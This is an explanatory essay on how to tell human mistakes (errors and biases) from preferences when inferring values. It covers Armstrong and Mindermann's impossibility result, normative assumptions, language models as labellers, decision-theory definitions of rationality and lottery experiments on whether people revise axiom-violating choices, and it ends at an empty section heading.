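# Telling mistakes from preferences with language-model judgment

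## Why behavior alone cannot show whether an action was a mistake

People do not always do what they want. When someone sends an email to the wrong colleague, or keeps paying for a gym and never goes, an onlooker who sees only the action cannot be sure whether it went against the person's aims or served an aim the onlooker does not know about. An action that serves the person's aims expresses a preference, and one that goes against them is a mistake. A mistake is an error if it is a one-off, such as a slip or a misreading, and a bias if it comes from a systematic tendency. People sort each other's actions this way all the time, and often agree. A machine that acts on people's behalf needs to do the same so that it can serve their preferences without repeating their mistakes. One recent idea is to give a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of human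 writing, a description of what someone did and ask it which label applies.

The difficulty first came up in reward inference, which means working out the goals or preferences behind a person's behavior and expressing them as a numerical reward. Most of the technical literature calls this inverse reinforcement learning. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the task as finding a reward that accounts for a record of the situations a person was in and what they did. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts, they wanted the reward partly to model how humans and animals learn, and partly to give to an artificial agent so that it could act well on its own. Inferring a reward has advantages over training the agent to copy the person, because a reward is often a much shorter description of behavior than a list of what to do in every situation, and a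 faithful copy includes the person's mistakes.

The early methods assumed that people act optimally. Later ones mostly assume that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, and a number called the rationality parameter, or beta, sets how much more often. This assumption works for random errors, which tend to cancel out, but works badly for bias, because a person who always errs in the same direction behaves the same way as a person who wants to go in that direction.

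### Planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we cannot learn both what people prefer and how rational they are from their behavior without further assumptions.

Their model has three parts. The policy, written π, gives the action the person takes in each possible situation. The reward R gives a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation. Between them stands the planner p, the process, good or faulty, by which the person turns preferences into actions. It takes a reward in and gives a policy out:

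p(R) = π

The term p represents all of the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias, and R represents everything they want. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy if it yields that policy. To give the observer every advantage, Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the policy π completely and can predict what the person would do in any situation, so further observation would add nothing.

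In this model, an action is a mistake if some other action would have done better under the reward R. The label therefore depends on the pair of planner and reward, but the observer has only the policy π. By the first theorem, for every policy and every reward there is a planner that produces that policy when given that reward. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. Observing behavior therefore cannot rule out any reward. Drawing on earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever a machine then does on the person's behalf, its shortfall under some reward is at least half the worst possible.

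Some ambiguities in reward inference were already known. One is harmless, since doubling every number in a reward does not change which actions are best. Another is that a single setting may reveal too little about the reward. If the person acts optimally, researchers can fix this by observing them in more settings, but more settings do not help when the planner is unknown in all of them.

Some compatible pairs are degenerate, meaning that one can build them mechanically from the policy. Let R_π be the reward that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and let the greedy planner always take the action with the highest immediate reward.

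| Pair | How it reads the person | What becomes of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy planner with R_π | Wants exactly what they do, and always succeeds | No action is ever a mistake |
| Anti-greedy planner with −R_π | Wants to avoid everything they do, and always fails | Every action is a mistake |
| Planner that always outputs π, with zero reward | Wants nothing and acts anyway | No mistakes, and no preferences either |
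| Any sensible pair with both signs flipped, (−p, −R) | Wants the opposite, and plans backwards | Successes and failures trade places |

The greedy planner counts as fully rational here because taking the actions that R_π rewards maximizes R_π. All four rows predict exactly the same behavior.

A brain may not contain two such parts. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that a reward function can represent human preferences, because people hold values they cannot trade off against each other and partly construct their preferences as they go. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* treats the split as a way of looking at a person. This is close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, but its purpose is to work out what to do for someone rather than to predict their behavior. If the split is a stance, it is even less surprising that behavior does not determine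 where to make the split.

### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor does not help rule out the absurd-looking pairs in the table. Occam's razor is the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data, and it is the usual way to reject absurd ones. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the explanation.

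Given any compatible pair, a program can recover π by running p on R, which takes hardly any extra code. So no compatible pair can be much shorter than π itself. In the other direction, a program that already has π can build the first three pairs of the table in a few lines. R_π needs only a check of whether an action matches π, the greedy planner needs only a search for the largest number, and a zero reward needs next to nothing. Each of these pairs therefore lies within a small constant of the shortest compatible pair there is. Flipping the signs of a sensible pair costs two minus signs, so simplicity gives almost no ground for choosing between what a person wants and its exact opposite. (All this assumes a reasonable programming language. One could rig a language so that the sensible pair is the single character 0, but only by knowing the answer beforehand.)

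The remaining claim is that a sensible pair, one that fits human judgments of when people are being irrational, is longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but label it a conjecture. Their main example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls a person's estimates toward it. A planner that includes anchoring must specify how strong the pull is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it differs between people. Judgments of rationality also vary between cultures, between people in one culture, and within one person depending on the order of the questions. A sensible pair would therefore contain information about the person judging as well as the person who acted.

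This is the weakest part of the argument. It shows that a sensible pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the degenerate pairs, which must also encode complicated human behavior. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces someone's behavior π computes it from their actual preferences and biases. Then the degenerate pairs, which all contain π, would also contain the sensible pair and be slightly longer, so the razor would choose correctly. The paper does not exclude this. Even so, the lengths would differ by only a few symbols, and switching to another reasonable programming language can change them by more than that.

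*Preferences and biases, the information argument* supports the conjecture with a shorter argument, that preferences and biases together contain more information than behavior does, so behavior cannot supply all of it. A reader objected that human behavior also contains a great deal of information, including much that we leave out as irrelevant when we model a person as an agent with beliefs and preferences. The reply was that "people are fully rational and always do what they want" still explains all of that behavior, and does so more simply than any explanation that includes biases.

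The objection seems right about the counting. Hesitations, tone of voice and a second glance at the price tag are all behavior, and nobody has shown that preferences and biases outnumber all such observations. But the extra detail still has to be interpreted. A pause before paying may reflect doubt about the purchase or enjoyment of the moment, and an observer who treats it as a sign of a mistake has already assumed something about what pauses mean.

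Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, cautions in a note to Armstrong's plain-language version of the argument that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly carry over to the simplicity penalties engineers use in machine learning, though he finds it suggestive. Armstrong and Mindermann did check complexity measures that count a program's running time as well as its length. The result still holds for the pair whose planner ignores its reward, and it holds for the other two degenerate pairs with an added technical assumption.

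### A bidder who hears a number

Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, reduced the problem to a chocolate auction. The rules make it best for each bidder to bid what the chocolate is worth to them. Before each sale, the announcer mentions a random number, either 60 or 0, and then describes milk chocolate as "sweet" or dark chocolate as "sour". One bidder behaves as follows.

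| Number mentioned | Bid for milk ("sweet") | Bid for dark ("sour") |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | €50 | €40 |
| 0 | €30 | €20 |

On the natural reading, milk chocolate is worth €40 to this bidder and dark chocolate €30, and the random number moves each bid €10 up or down. This is anchoring, a bias. But the same bids in the table would be rational if the bidder enjoyed naming a price near a number they had just heard, and that enjoyment was worth €10 to them. The €10 difference would then express a preference.

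Other readings also fit the bids. Perhaps the bidder prefers dark chocolate, valuing it at €40 and the alternative at €30, but the pleasant word "sweet" adds €10 to a bid and the unpleasant word "sour" subtracts €10. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* counts six compatible pairs in all, so identifying the right one takes about two and a half bits of information that the bids do not contain.

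If a machine bids for this person when the announcer has said 60 and milk chocolate is on sale, the right bid depends on how we interpret the person's behavior. The machine should bid €40 if the pull of the number is a bias and €50 if it is a preference. If the person secretly prefers dark chocolate, and both the number and the word are biasing their bids, it should bid €30.

Letting the bidder choose the number would not settle whether the bids reflect a bias or a preference. A bidder who enjoys matching numbers should ask for 0, to have the pleasure of naming a low price, while one who knows they suffer from anchoring should ask for their true valuation, to cancel the effect. Asking for the true valuation would therefore seem to confirm the bias reading. But the preference reading still fits if the bidder also has a preference for naming their true valuation when asked to pick a number.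 This added preference seems contrived, as Armstrong agrees, because everyone who thinks about the case already assumes that people want money, treat one euro like another, and do not care about random numbers. Those assumptions are true of people, but they did not come from the bids.

Data can rule out some explanations of behavior. *Bias in rationality is much worse than noise* models a shopper who values a keyboard at $25, with some random variation. After the shopper thinks about the last two digits of their social security number, the valuation becomes three quarters of $25 plus one quarter of those digits. The digits average about 50, so the mean offer is $31.25. A few offers favor the simplest theory, a $25 preference plus noise, but many offers centered on $31.25 rule it out. Two theories remain: either the shopper has a $25 preference and anchors on the digits when planning, or the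 preference itself depends on the digits and the planning is rational apart from noise. These theories fit equally well and are about equally complex, and no number of further offers can show which is right.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that an AI system can tell preferences from bias by actively intervening, if the bias depends on what the person believes, as confirmation bias does. The proof does not cover static biases, and an anchoring effect that adds €10 whatever the bidder believes appears to be one. The condition that the bias depends on beliefs is an assumption about the planner, so the result is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's.

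### Normative assumptions

Humans manage to tell mistakes from preferences, even though the theorem applies to them as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions not derived from observing behavior. These "normative assumptions" are about which parts of behavior express preferences and which are failures. A normative assumption distinguishes between two pairs that generate the same policy.

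One normative assumption is that if people say they regret an action, they probably do. *Normative assumptions* examines how people talk about rationality to find others. People don't think it irrational to prefer cereal in the morning and curry at lunch, because the time of day is a fair reason to want different food. They call a change of behavior irrational when they think its cause shouldn't matter, so a judgment of bias depends on a view of what should matter.

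The post compares three versions of the bidding experiment. In the standard version, a random number shifts the buyer's offer. In the second, the seller first insults or flatters the buyer, who presumably offers more after flattery. The third is the same as the second, but the scene is broadcast to the public. The offer shifts in all three, but the post treats the shift as a bias in the random-number version, as perfectly rational in the public insult version, and as somewhere in between in the private one. People recognize pride and reputation as worth caring about, but not an offer's closeness to a random number. The insult versions are thought experiments, and other people or cultures might classify the cases differently.

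One commenter in *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* proposed giving a machine just two such assumptions, that human values are simple and that people are quite good at fulfilling them. The reply was that the machine would then deduce the wrong values, because a demand for simple values pushes it toward concluding that people have none. In a debate with Armstrong, another reader said that he had picked up a kitchen knife that morning and made a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. He argued that this fact alone rules out the anti-rational pairs and the pair with no preferences. Armstrong agreed that any particular wrong reward is easy to reject, but he worried that a great many others remain that are simpler than the right one, and that someone who keeps adding facts to exclude them ends up specifying the right reward by hand.

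*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) presents the same disagreement as two scenarios. In the optimistic one, a person labels a few examples, such as "this case of anchoring is a bias". The labels give the algorithm a rough idea of what a preference is, and it can then read psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels as information about people. In the pessimistic one, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Anchoring has more in common with a taste for sweet things than with racial prejudice or hindsight bias, and the algorithm forms categories that match the human ones on the labelled cases but are wrong elsewhere. It then can't use the psychology papers to learn about people, because without some grasp of preferences it can treat them only as more human behavior.

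Other kinds of outside information might reduce the number of assumptions needed. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behavior on tasks whose rewards are already known and using it to learn how behavior maps to reward. Replying to Armstrong, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of, since some biases, such as impatience, affect actions more than approval. The first idea still needs someone to say what the true rewards are, and the second needs someone to decide whether to believe actions or approval when they conflict.

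### Language models as a source of the missing assumptions

Armstrong later proposed that language models already have the normative assumptions that the theorem shows behavior alone cannot provide. People often write about what others wanted and where they went wrong, and models learn both the stated and unstated assumptions in this writing. A user can then describe some behavior in its context and ask the model what the goal was. Armstrong tried this on GPT-3, an early model from OpenAI, with short stories about a chess player, and found its answers sensible.

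The proposal does not refute the theorem. Text is human behavior too, and one of the simplest explanations of it is still that people are always rational and write whatever suits them. Anyone who accepts a language model's label adds a normative assumption that the way people write about mistakes is a fair guide to what mistakes are. This assumption is reasonable, and making it takes much less work than writing down every bias by hand. But it also means that the labels can be no better than the judgments in the writing, including where writers disagree or share a blind spot.

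The first of Armstrong's two caveats is that a language model of this kind works on words, and somebody has to make sure that the words are tied to the world. Philosophers call this symbol grounding. Armstrong and Mindermann had already met the problem in a poker example. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. Either she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she wants to please him by losing and has guessed from his confidence that his hand is better. If we could read the program in Alice's head, a step called "estimate from cards" would settle the matter, but only if that name meant what it appears to mean. Similarly, a model that labels human actions from text sees a description of each action, and whoever writes "she absent-mindedly took the wrong coat" has already labelled the action a mistake.

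The second caveat is that concepts must extend correctly to new situations. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong pointed out that an old concept sometimes has one natural extension and sometimes several. The everyday idea of temperature, for example, split into the physicist's quantity and the feeling of being hot or cold. He thinks people have extended moral concepts tolerably well in the past, as when the claim that all men are created equal was extended to support votes for women, but he knows of no theory on which such extensions must succeed or must fail. "Mistake" could split in the same way. In familiar cases, the actions a person would take back are mostly the same ones other people would call irrational, so a labelling model can learn the word without having to choose between the two meanings.

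## Defining the labels: error, bias and preference

A labeller needs a rule for the cases where the person and other people disagree about whether an action was a mistake.

Before applying that rule, a labeller has to make some smaller decisions. Suppose a man takes a taxi to the airport at noon and misses his flight. He may have been right to take a taxi rather than the bus, but wrong to leave at noon rather than at eleven, so the labeller has to say which alternative the action is being compared with. The labeller also has to decide what information counts. If a truck overturned at half past twelve and blocked the road, leaving at noon was not a mistake, because he could not have known about it when he left. Finally, the labeller has to account for the effort of deciding. The man could have spent the previous evening studying traffic records, but perhaps he was right not to.

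### Whose verdict counts

In *Questions in Decision Theory*, the decision theorist Gilboa (2010) lets the person who acted judge whether their behavior was rational. A way of behaving is rational for someone if they do not wish to change it after seeing an analysis of it, and irrational if they do. In *Models in Decision Theory and Economics*, Gilboa calls rationality in this sense robustness.

The analysis must not contain new facts. Someone who makes a sensible bet, loses and regrets it was still rational, because the regret comes from learning the result. But if someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and wants to change one of these choices when a theorist points out the cycle, then an argument alone has changed their mind, and the original choices were irrational by their own judgment.

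The usual alternative is to judge choices by an outside norm. The best-known norms are the axioms of expected utility theory, under which a person should value a gamble by averaging the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. One axiom forbids circular preferences. An observer can check choices against the axioms without speaking to the person, whereas Gilboa's test requires a conversation. Gilboa accepts that his test is therefore hard to apply to organizations, animals and computer programs. It can also classify two people differently when they did the same thing.

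An outside norm is less objective than it looks, because applying it takes judgment. The axioms do not specify whether cereal at breakfast and cereal at lunch are the same option, so anyone applying them must make a normative assumption about what the person may reasonably care about. In *On choice inconsistency*, Oliver (2024) also questions whether inconsistency implies error. Welfare economics assumes that people ought to maximize utility and should therefore be consistent. Behavioral economists found that people are systematically inconsistent, but Oliver observes that these economists have tended to keep the assumption.

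Gilboa defends his test on practical grounds. If people change their choices once they understand the theory, teaching it to them helps them by their own standards. If they still make the same choices, teaching is a waste of time, and the theorist should change the theory. He expects that teaching can correct many famous errors in judging probabilities, since most people who make them can come to see that they were wrong.

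He also points out that the test can give an odd result. Suppose two people make the same pair of choices, which together break an axiom, and a theorist explains the problem to both. One understands and wants to change, while the other doesn't understand the explanation. The test classifies only the person who understood as irrational. Later endorsement, where a person looks again at an action and judges that it was what they wanted, is therefore weak evidence of a preference unless the person has understood the case against it. A labeller can check this by asking the person to explain the argument back.

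Gilboa and his co-authors later distinguished two kinds of rationality. A decision is objectively rational if one could convince any reasonable person that it is right, and subjectively rational if nobody can convince the decision maker that it is wrong. Most everyday choices, such as which of two decent jobs to take, are rational only in the subjective sense. Subjective rationality is enough for a choice to count as a preference, so a rater who thinks "I would never have done that" has found a difference in taste and needs a further reason to call the action a mistake.

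Gilboa's test is less useful for slips. A woman who emails the wrong colleague regrets it as soon as she learns who received the message. The test excludes what she has learned because it is a new fact, even though the colleague's name was on her screen when she sent the email. The test needs a way to separate what she could not have known from what she knew and failed to use.

### Where a decision can go wrong

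In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, the economists Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) break a decision into stages. A person must work out what the options are and what each would lead to (characterization), have a criterion for which consequences are better (normative judgment), and find and take the best option by that criterion (optimization).

In their notation, the person chooses an action x from a set of options X. Given the information I that the person has, F(y | x; I) is the probability distribution of the consequences y that follow from x. The function u scores such distributions by the person's own objectives. The best choice solves

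max over x in X of u(F(· | x; I))

Each part of the formula can fail, as the gym member who pays every month and never goes can illustrate.

| Failure | In the formula | What the gym member might have done |
|---|---|---|
| Characterization failure | Takes the options to be Z instead of X, or the consequences to follow G instead of F | Forgot that the membership renews automatically |
| Optimization failure | Has the right options, consequences and objectives but misses the best choice | Knows she can cancel, but leaves that option out whenever she reviews her spending |
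| Judgment failure | Pursues v when her objectives are u | Keeps the membership for the prestige, which is not what she really values |

The formula handles both the traveler's case and the email case because it holds information fixed at what the person had. The traveler could not have learned about the truck from anything he knew at noon. The woman with the email had the name in front of her but believed it was someone else's, so she mischaracterized her options.

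A failure at any stage makes the decision process unreliable, but the choice may still turn out right by luck. The gym member who forgot about the renewal might have renewed anyway. So a labeller who finds a misunderstanding can call the choice a mistake only if the person would have chosen differently without it.

Bernheim and his co-authors doubt that anyone can demonstrate a judgment failure. They ask what evidence could prove that someone who understood the options perfectly, and picked the best one by their own criterion, should have had a different criterion. One example is the claim that people drink too many sugary drinks because they put too little weight on health. A researcher might show that drinkers care about health but don't think about it when they buy, that they have false beliefs about the risks, or that they don't grasp what those risks mean for how long and how well they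 will live. Any of these findings could justify calling the drinking excessive, but it would be evidence of a characterization failure rather than a judgment failure. If a drinker knows all the consequences and still thinks the drink is worth it, there are no facts left that could correct them.

This argument seems right against outside observers, but it is less decisive when the person says her own judgment failed. Years after taking a prestigious job, she may say, "I knew exactly what it would be like, and I was chasing the wrong thing." She is the one person entitled to make that claim, but it is hard to tell whether she has discovered what she wanted all along or has come to want something else. If her wants have changed, the job was what she wanted when she took it.

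Basing the labels on what people understood avoids circular reasoning, in which the labeller identifies mistakes by comparing choices with true preferences and identifies true preferences by discarding the mistakes. The labels still depend partly on preferences, because which facts a person needs to understand depends on what they care about. Bernheim and colleagues give the example of a gamble's average payoff, which matters to some people and not to others. A researcher who leaves it out of the questions will miss some real misunderstandings, while one who includes it will wrongly count as confused people who get the average wrong but never cared about it.

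Bernheim and his co-authors prefer the word "improvable" to "mistake". A choice is improvable if a planner with the same information as the person, full knowledge of the person's objectives and a perfect ability to find the best option would have chosen differently. Suppose a shopper takes the usual brand of rice without comparing thirty prices, and pays 40 cents too much. The choice is improvable because the planner would have found the cheaper bag. But it was not a mistake if avoiding the time and trouble of comparing prices was worth more than 40 cents to the shopper. "Improvable" therefore covers every mistake and also some sensible shortcuts. They use the wider word because it is hard to establish which shortcuts are worthwhile.

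A machine that shops for this person should buy the cheaper rice, since it can easily compare prices. But it should not conclude that the shopper is careless with money or loves the usual brand.

Their framework also rules out treating "preference" as the default. If a test finds a misunderstanding, they take that as a reason not to infer the person's values from the choice. Otherwise, they conclude only that the choice is free of the particular fault that was tested for.

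### One lottery under each definition

A choice between the following two lotteries, from *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026), shows how much its label depends on the definition. One random draw determines which of four states occurs, and each lottery pays the amount shown for that state.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
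| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
| L1 pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| L2 pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Adding up the columns shows that both gambles have a 20% chance of paying €30. L1 has a 42% chance of paying €9, L2 has a 38% chance, and both otherwise pay nothing. The only difference is that L1 is four percentage points more likely to pay €9 instead of nothing, which is worth 36 cents on average. Economists say that L1 dominates L2. When Graham Loomes and colleagues offered this choice in 1992, with payoffs in pounds and a third as large, 42% of their 90 subjects chose L2.

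All of those subjects chose wrongly by the outside norm, because they violated dominance, which is among the least controversial requirements of expected utility theory. That verdict does not depend on anything the subjects might say.

The other definitions require us to know more about the chooser. Suppose she read the table carelessly and matched the 42% to the wrong row, so that L2 seemed to offer the better chance of €9. She has mischaracterized her options and would switch if she looked again. If she does not usually misread tables, this is an error.

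Now suppose she read every number correctly and wants only money. She compared the lotteries column by column without adding up the probabilities, and focused mostly on the largest gap, €30 against nothing in state 4. If someone adds up the probabilities for her, she switches to L1, so her choice was irrational by Gilboa's test. Bernheim and his co-authors would say she either failed to work out what the lotteries offered or failed to pick the better one. If she is drawn to the largest gap whenever a table puts payoffs side by side, her error is labelled a bias. The 42% figure does not establish such a tendency, since people choosing at random would take L2 about half the time.

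She may also have chosen L2 to avoid regret. If she had taken L1 and state 4 had come up, she would have got nothing and known that L2 would have paid €30. Herweg and colleagues offer this as a reason why someone might rationally choose L2. Whether the reason is good enough depends on how regret grows with the amount missed. With L1 she could miss out on €9 in state 1 and €30 in state 4. With L2 she could miss out on €21 in state 2 and €9 in state 3. If regret grows in proportion to the amount, the expected regret is 7.62 for L1 and 7.98 for L2, so L1 is still the better choice. If regret grows with the square of the amount, it is about 195 for L1 and 122 for L2. So a person who minds one large miss much more than a few small ones has a reason to give up 36 cents on average and take L2.

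This chooser can listen to the whole argument about dominance, agree with every step and still keep L2, so her choice passes Gilboa's test. It also fits the formula if the consequences y include regret as well as money. An observer who replies that regret shouldn't matter is alleging a judgment failure, which is hard to prove. But she might be making a factual mistake by overestimating how bad she would feel, and that would be a characterization failure.

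Changing how the lotteries are displayed does not settle whether people choose L2 by mistake or to avoid regret. When Herweg and his co-authors listed each lottery's payoffs in increasing order, without showing which payoffs went together, nobody chose L2. Both explanations predict this result, because the list makes the dominance easy to see and also removes the side-by-side comparison that makes regret easy to imagine.

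### Four labels and what each requires

A labeller can combine these definitions into a four-label scheme. Each label describes how an action compares with a stated alternative, given what the person knew at the time.

| Label | Facts the labeller needs |
|---|---|
| Error | The person misunderstood the options or failed to do what they intended. They would otherwise have taken the alternative. Nothing suggests that they regularly fail in this way. |
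| Bias | The person misunderstood the options or failed to choose by their own criterion, and would otherwise have taken the alternative. The same failure recurs and pushes in the same direction. |
| Preference | The person understood the options and did what they intended. They would keep the choice after hearing, and understanding, the case for the alternative. |
| Cannot tell | One of the facts needed for the other labels is missing, or the facts conflict. |

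The scheme follows Gilboa in making the person the final judge, and Bernheim and his co-authors in requiring evidence of what the person understood. Outside norms have a smaller role, so a dominated choice or circular preferences are good reason to look for a misunderstanding but not enough to justify a label.

A description of a single action rarely supplies everything in the table. It may show that something went wrong, but not whether the same failure happens on other occasions. A labeller can draw on research about people in general, for instance by calling a bid a case of anchoring because anchoring is common. But that is a guess about this particular bidder, and it would be wrong about the one who enjoys matching numbers. When the person clearly made a mistake but it is unclear whether it was a one-off, the accurate label is "mistake", which leaves open whether it was an error or a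 bias.

A person's doubts about a choice also aren't enough to show that it was a mistake. Bernheim and his co-authors list eight things that people may mean when they say they lack confidence in a choice, four of which suggest that they suspect a mistake. They may be unsure that they understood the options, worry that they misapplied their own criteria, admit that they hadn't thought through what they wanted, or distrust a mental shortcut they used. In the other four cases, they may have fuzzy preferences, with more than one right way to think about what matters, not know how an outcome will feel, have knowingly chosen something risky, or find the options almost equally good. "I wasn't sure about it" therefore supports the label "cannot tell" until the person says why. If the options were almost equally good, there is little more to find out, and calling the choice a preference would make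 a near tie look like a strong desire.

Some actions need more than one label because they have more than one part. In Armstrong's auction, a bidder who hears the number 60 and then offers €50 for milk chocolate wants the chocolate. On the natural reading, the decision to bid expresses a preference and the last €10 of the bid reflects a bias. We can separate the two by specifying the alternative, since comparing the bid with not bidding shows the preference, and comparing it with a bid of €40 shows the bias.

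Weakness of will is harder to classify, because the person's judgments conflict. Take a smoker who has read every warning, so there is nothing left to explain to him. He resolves on Monday to quit and smokes on Tuesday evening. He says he wishes he behaved differently, so by the wording of Gilboa's test his smoking is irrational for him. But Gilboa also suggests that an observer can sometimes measure regret by offering the same decision again after the explanation. This smoker would light another cigarette, so by that measure his smoking is rational. The formula doesn't resolve the conflict either, because smoking was a failure to choose the best option if his objectives are the ones he had on Monday, but not if they are the ones he had on Tuesday.

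A reasonable rule is to collect a smoker's judgments from before and after he smokes. If he rejects the cigarette on Monday and again on Wednesday, after smoking it, and the pattern repeats, the label is bias. A labeller who uses this rule assumes that two calm judgments outweigh one made during a craving, and should say so. The earlier and later judgments can also disagree. A woman resolves to save, spends the money on a trip with friends and is glad she did. She may be glad because she wanted the trip more than the savings, or only because the trip went well, which she could not have known when she paid. The label is "cannot tell" until she says whether she would defend the decision given what she knew then.

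The labeller has to judge a habit separately from the action it produces. A man who means to stop at the pharmacy drives straight home out of habit. Missing the pharmacy was an error, because he failed to do what he intended. Driving home without thinking about the route is a mental shortcut that serves him well on most days, and he would probably keep the habit even if someone pointed out that it can make him miss a stop. If he misses the pharmacy every week and would gladly give up the habit to prevent that, the label changes from error to bias.

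## Finding out what the person endorses on reflection

An action counts as a preference only if the person would stick with it after hearing and understanding the case for the alternative. To find out, someone has to make that case to them and record their answer. Economists have mostly done this with lotteries, because they can state the case against a lottery choice exactly and pay people according to what they decide.

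The statistician Leonard Savage revised one of his own preferences on reflection. At a conference in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose between some gambles. Savage preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these choices violate an axiom of his own theory. He later pictured each gamble as 100 numbered tickets. In each pair, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so only the other 11 matter, and those 11 offer the same payoffs in both pairs. He changed his second choice and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

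Savage had invented the theory he was judging himself by, and other people are less attached to it. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people arguments for and against the same axiom, and few of them revised their choices. Later experiments have used real money and many more people, but their estimates of how often people revise a choice differ, largely because researchers asked in different ways.

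### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted to follow before giving them a chance to break any. They presented each rule as a pattern of colored circles, with each circle standing for an unknown lottery with prizes between $0 and $30. One rule was that someone who picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C. Subjects could have the rule determine that last choice or make it themselves. Since people generally dislike having others choose for them, accepting a rule was a fairly strong sign of approval.

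Six of the rules were axioms of decision theory, six reversed those axioms (for instance, by picking C over A in the example above), and six were meaningless. Someone who accepts rules to please the experimenter or save effort should accept the reversed ones too, but subjects accepted the axioms about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10% of the time.

The subjects then made choices in 33 lottery problems, many of which had led people into errors in earlier studies. Accepting an axiom did not make subjects more likely to follow it. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not accepted it, a difference that could be due to chance.

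In one such problem, a subject might choose between these three lotteries:

- Black: a 20% chance of $10
- Gray: a 40% chance of $6
- White: a 20% chance of $7

The white lottery is plainly worse than the black one, but its presence can make black look good by comparison. A subject who picks black from the three lotteries, but gray when only black and gray are on offer, has let an option nobody should want sway the choice. If the subject had earlier accepted a rule against this, then in the final stage of the experiment they saw the rule and both choices on one screen, with an explanation of how they conflicted. The subject could drop the rule, change the lottery choices, do both or leave everything alone. The dice that determined the payments were rolled at the end of the session, so nobody was reacting to a bad result.

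There were 468 such conflicts. In 47% of them, subjects changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom, which suggests the choices were mistakes. In 13%, they dropped the axiom and kept their choices, which suggests the choices were preferences. They left 37% unresolved, and in the remaining 3% they changed both or made changes that still broke the axiom. The experiment cannot separate errors from biases, because taking back a choice doesn't show whether the subject keeps making the same mistake.

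Some of the unresolved conflicts may only reflect tiredness. Subjects left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they faced one for a given axiom and 40% the last time, though this increase could be due to chance. In another version, where turning down a rule cost $1, subjects accepted more rules and so had more conflicts to work through. The share they left unresolved in that version rose from 33% to 65%. An unchanged answer late in a long session is therefore poor evidence of endorsement.

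### Differences between the axioms

Other researchers soon cited this result as evidence that people break axioms by mistake. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed the data and found that whether it supports this conclusion depends on the axiom. The original test had treated several revisions by one person as independent and given more weight to axioms with more lottery problems. After they corrected for both, subjects were still more likely overall to bring their choices into line with a real axiom than with a reversed one. But for individual axioms, the difference was clear only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. The table gives the original revision rates.

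| Axiom | What it requires | Violations revised to fit the axiom | Violations revised to fit its reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 78% of 63 | 14% of 42 |
| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 66% of 41 | 0% of 22 |
| Consistency | If you pick A over B once, always do | 79% of 52 | 43% of 7 |
| Branch independence | Don't change your choice when a part shared by both lotteries changes | 55% of 22 | 25% of 8 |
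| Independence | Don't change your choice when both lotteries are mixed with the same third one | 34% of 96 | 24% of 29 |
| Dominance | Take the lottery that is at least as likely to reach every amount, and likelier to reach some | 29% of 194 | 44% of 16 |

Bayle and colleagues conclude there is no evidence that people see violations of the last four axioms as mistakes. This seems too strong for the consistency axiom. Subjects revised 79% of its violations, the highest rate in the table, and the comparison with the reversed axiom rests on only seven cases. The conclusion is more convincing for independence and dominance, where subjects revised about a third of violations or fewer and were roughly as willing to follow the reversed axiom as the original.

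The team also ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans, testing only the independence of irrelevant alternatives axiom. The main results replicated, with smaller effects. People accepted the real axiom more often than its reverse, broke it just as often whether or not they had accepted it, and were more willing to revise their choices to fit it.

Dominance is the most puzzling case. More subjects accepted it than any other axiom (90%), yet 85% of those who accepted it broke it at least once, and they usually kept the choice that broke it even after an explanation.

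| Lottery A | Lottery B |
|---|---|
| 10% chance of $2 | 5% chance of $2 |
| 5% chance of $16 | 5% chance of $3 |
| 85% chance of $19 | 90% chance of $19 |

Lottery B is better than lottery A, although read line by line they look similar except in the middle, where A pays $16 and B pays $3. Both include a 5% chance of $2 and an 85% chance of $19. The rest of A is a 5% chance of $2 and a 5% chance of $16, while the rest of B is a 5% chance of $3 and a 5% chance of $19.

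A subject who does not understand this will stick with A. Bayle and colleagues suspect that people often fail to recognize violations of the more complicated axioms, even when someone points them out. If so, many of the choices subjects kept were mistakes they never saw, and should be labeled "cannot tell".

### Confronting people with their own answers

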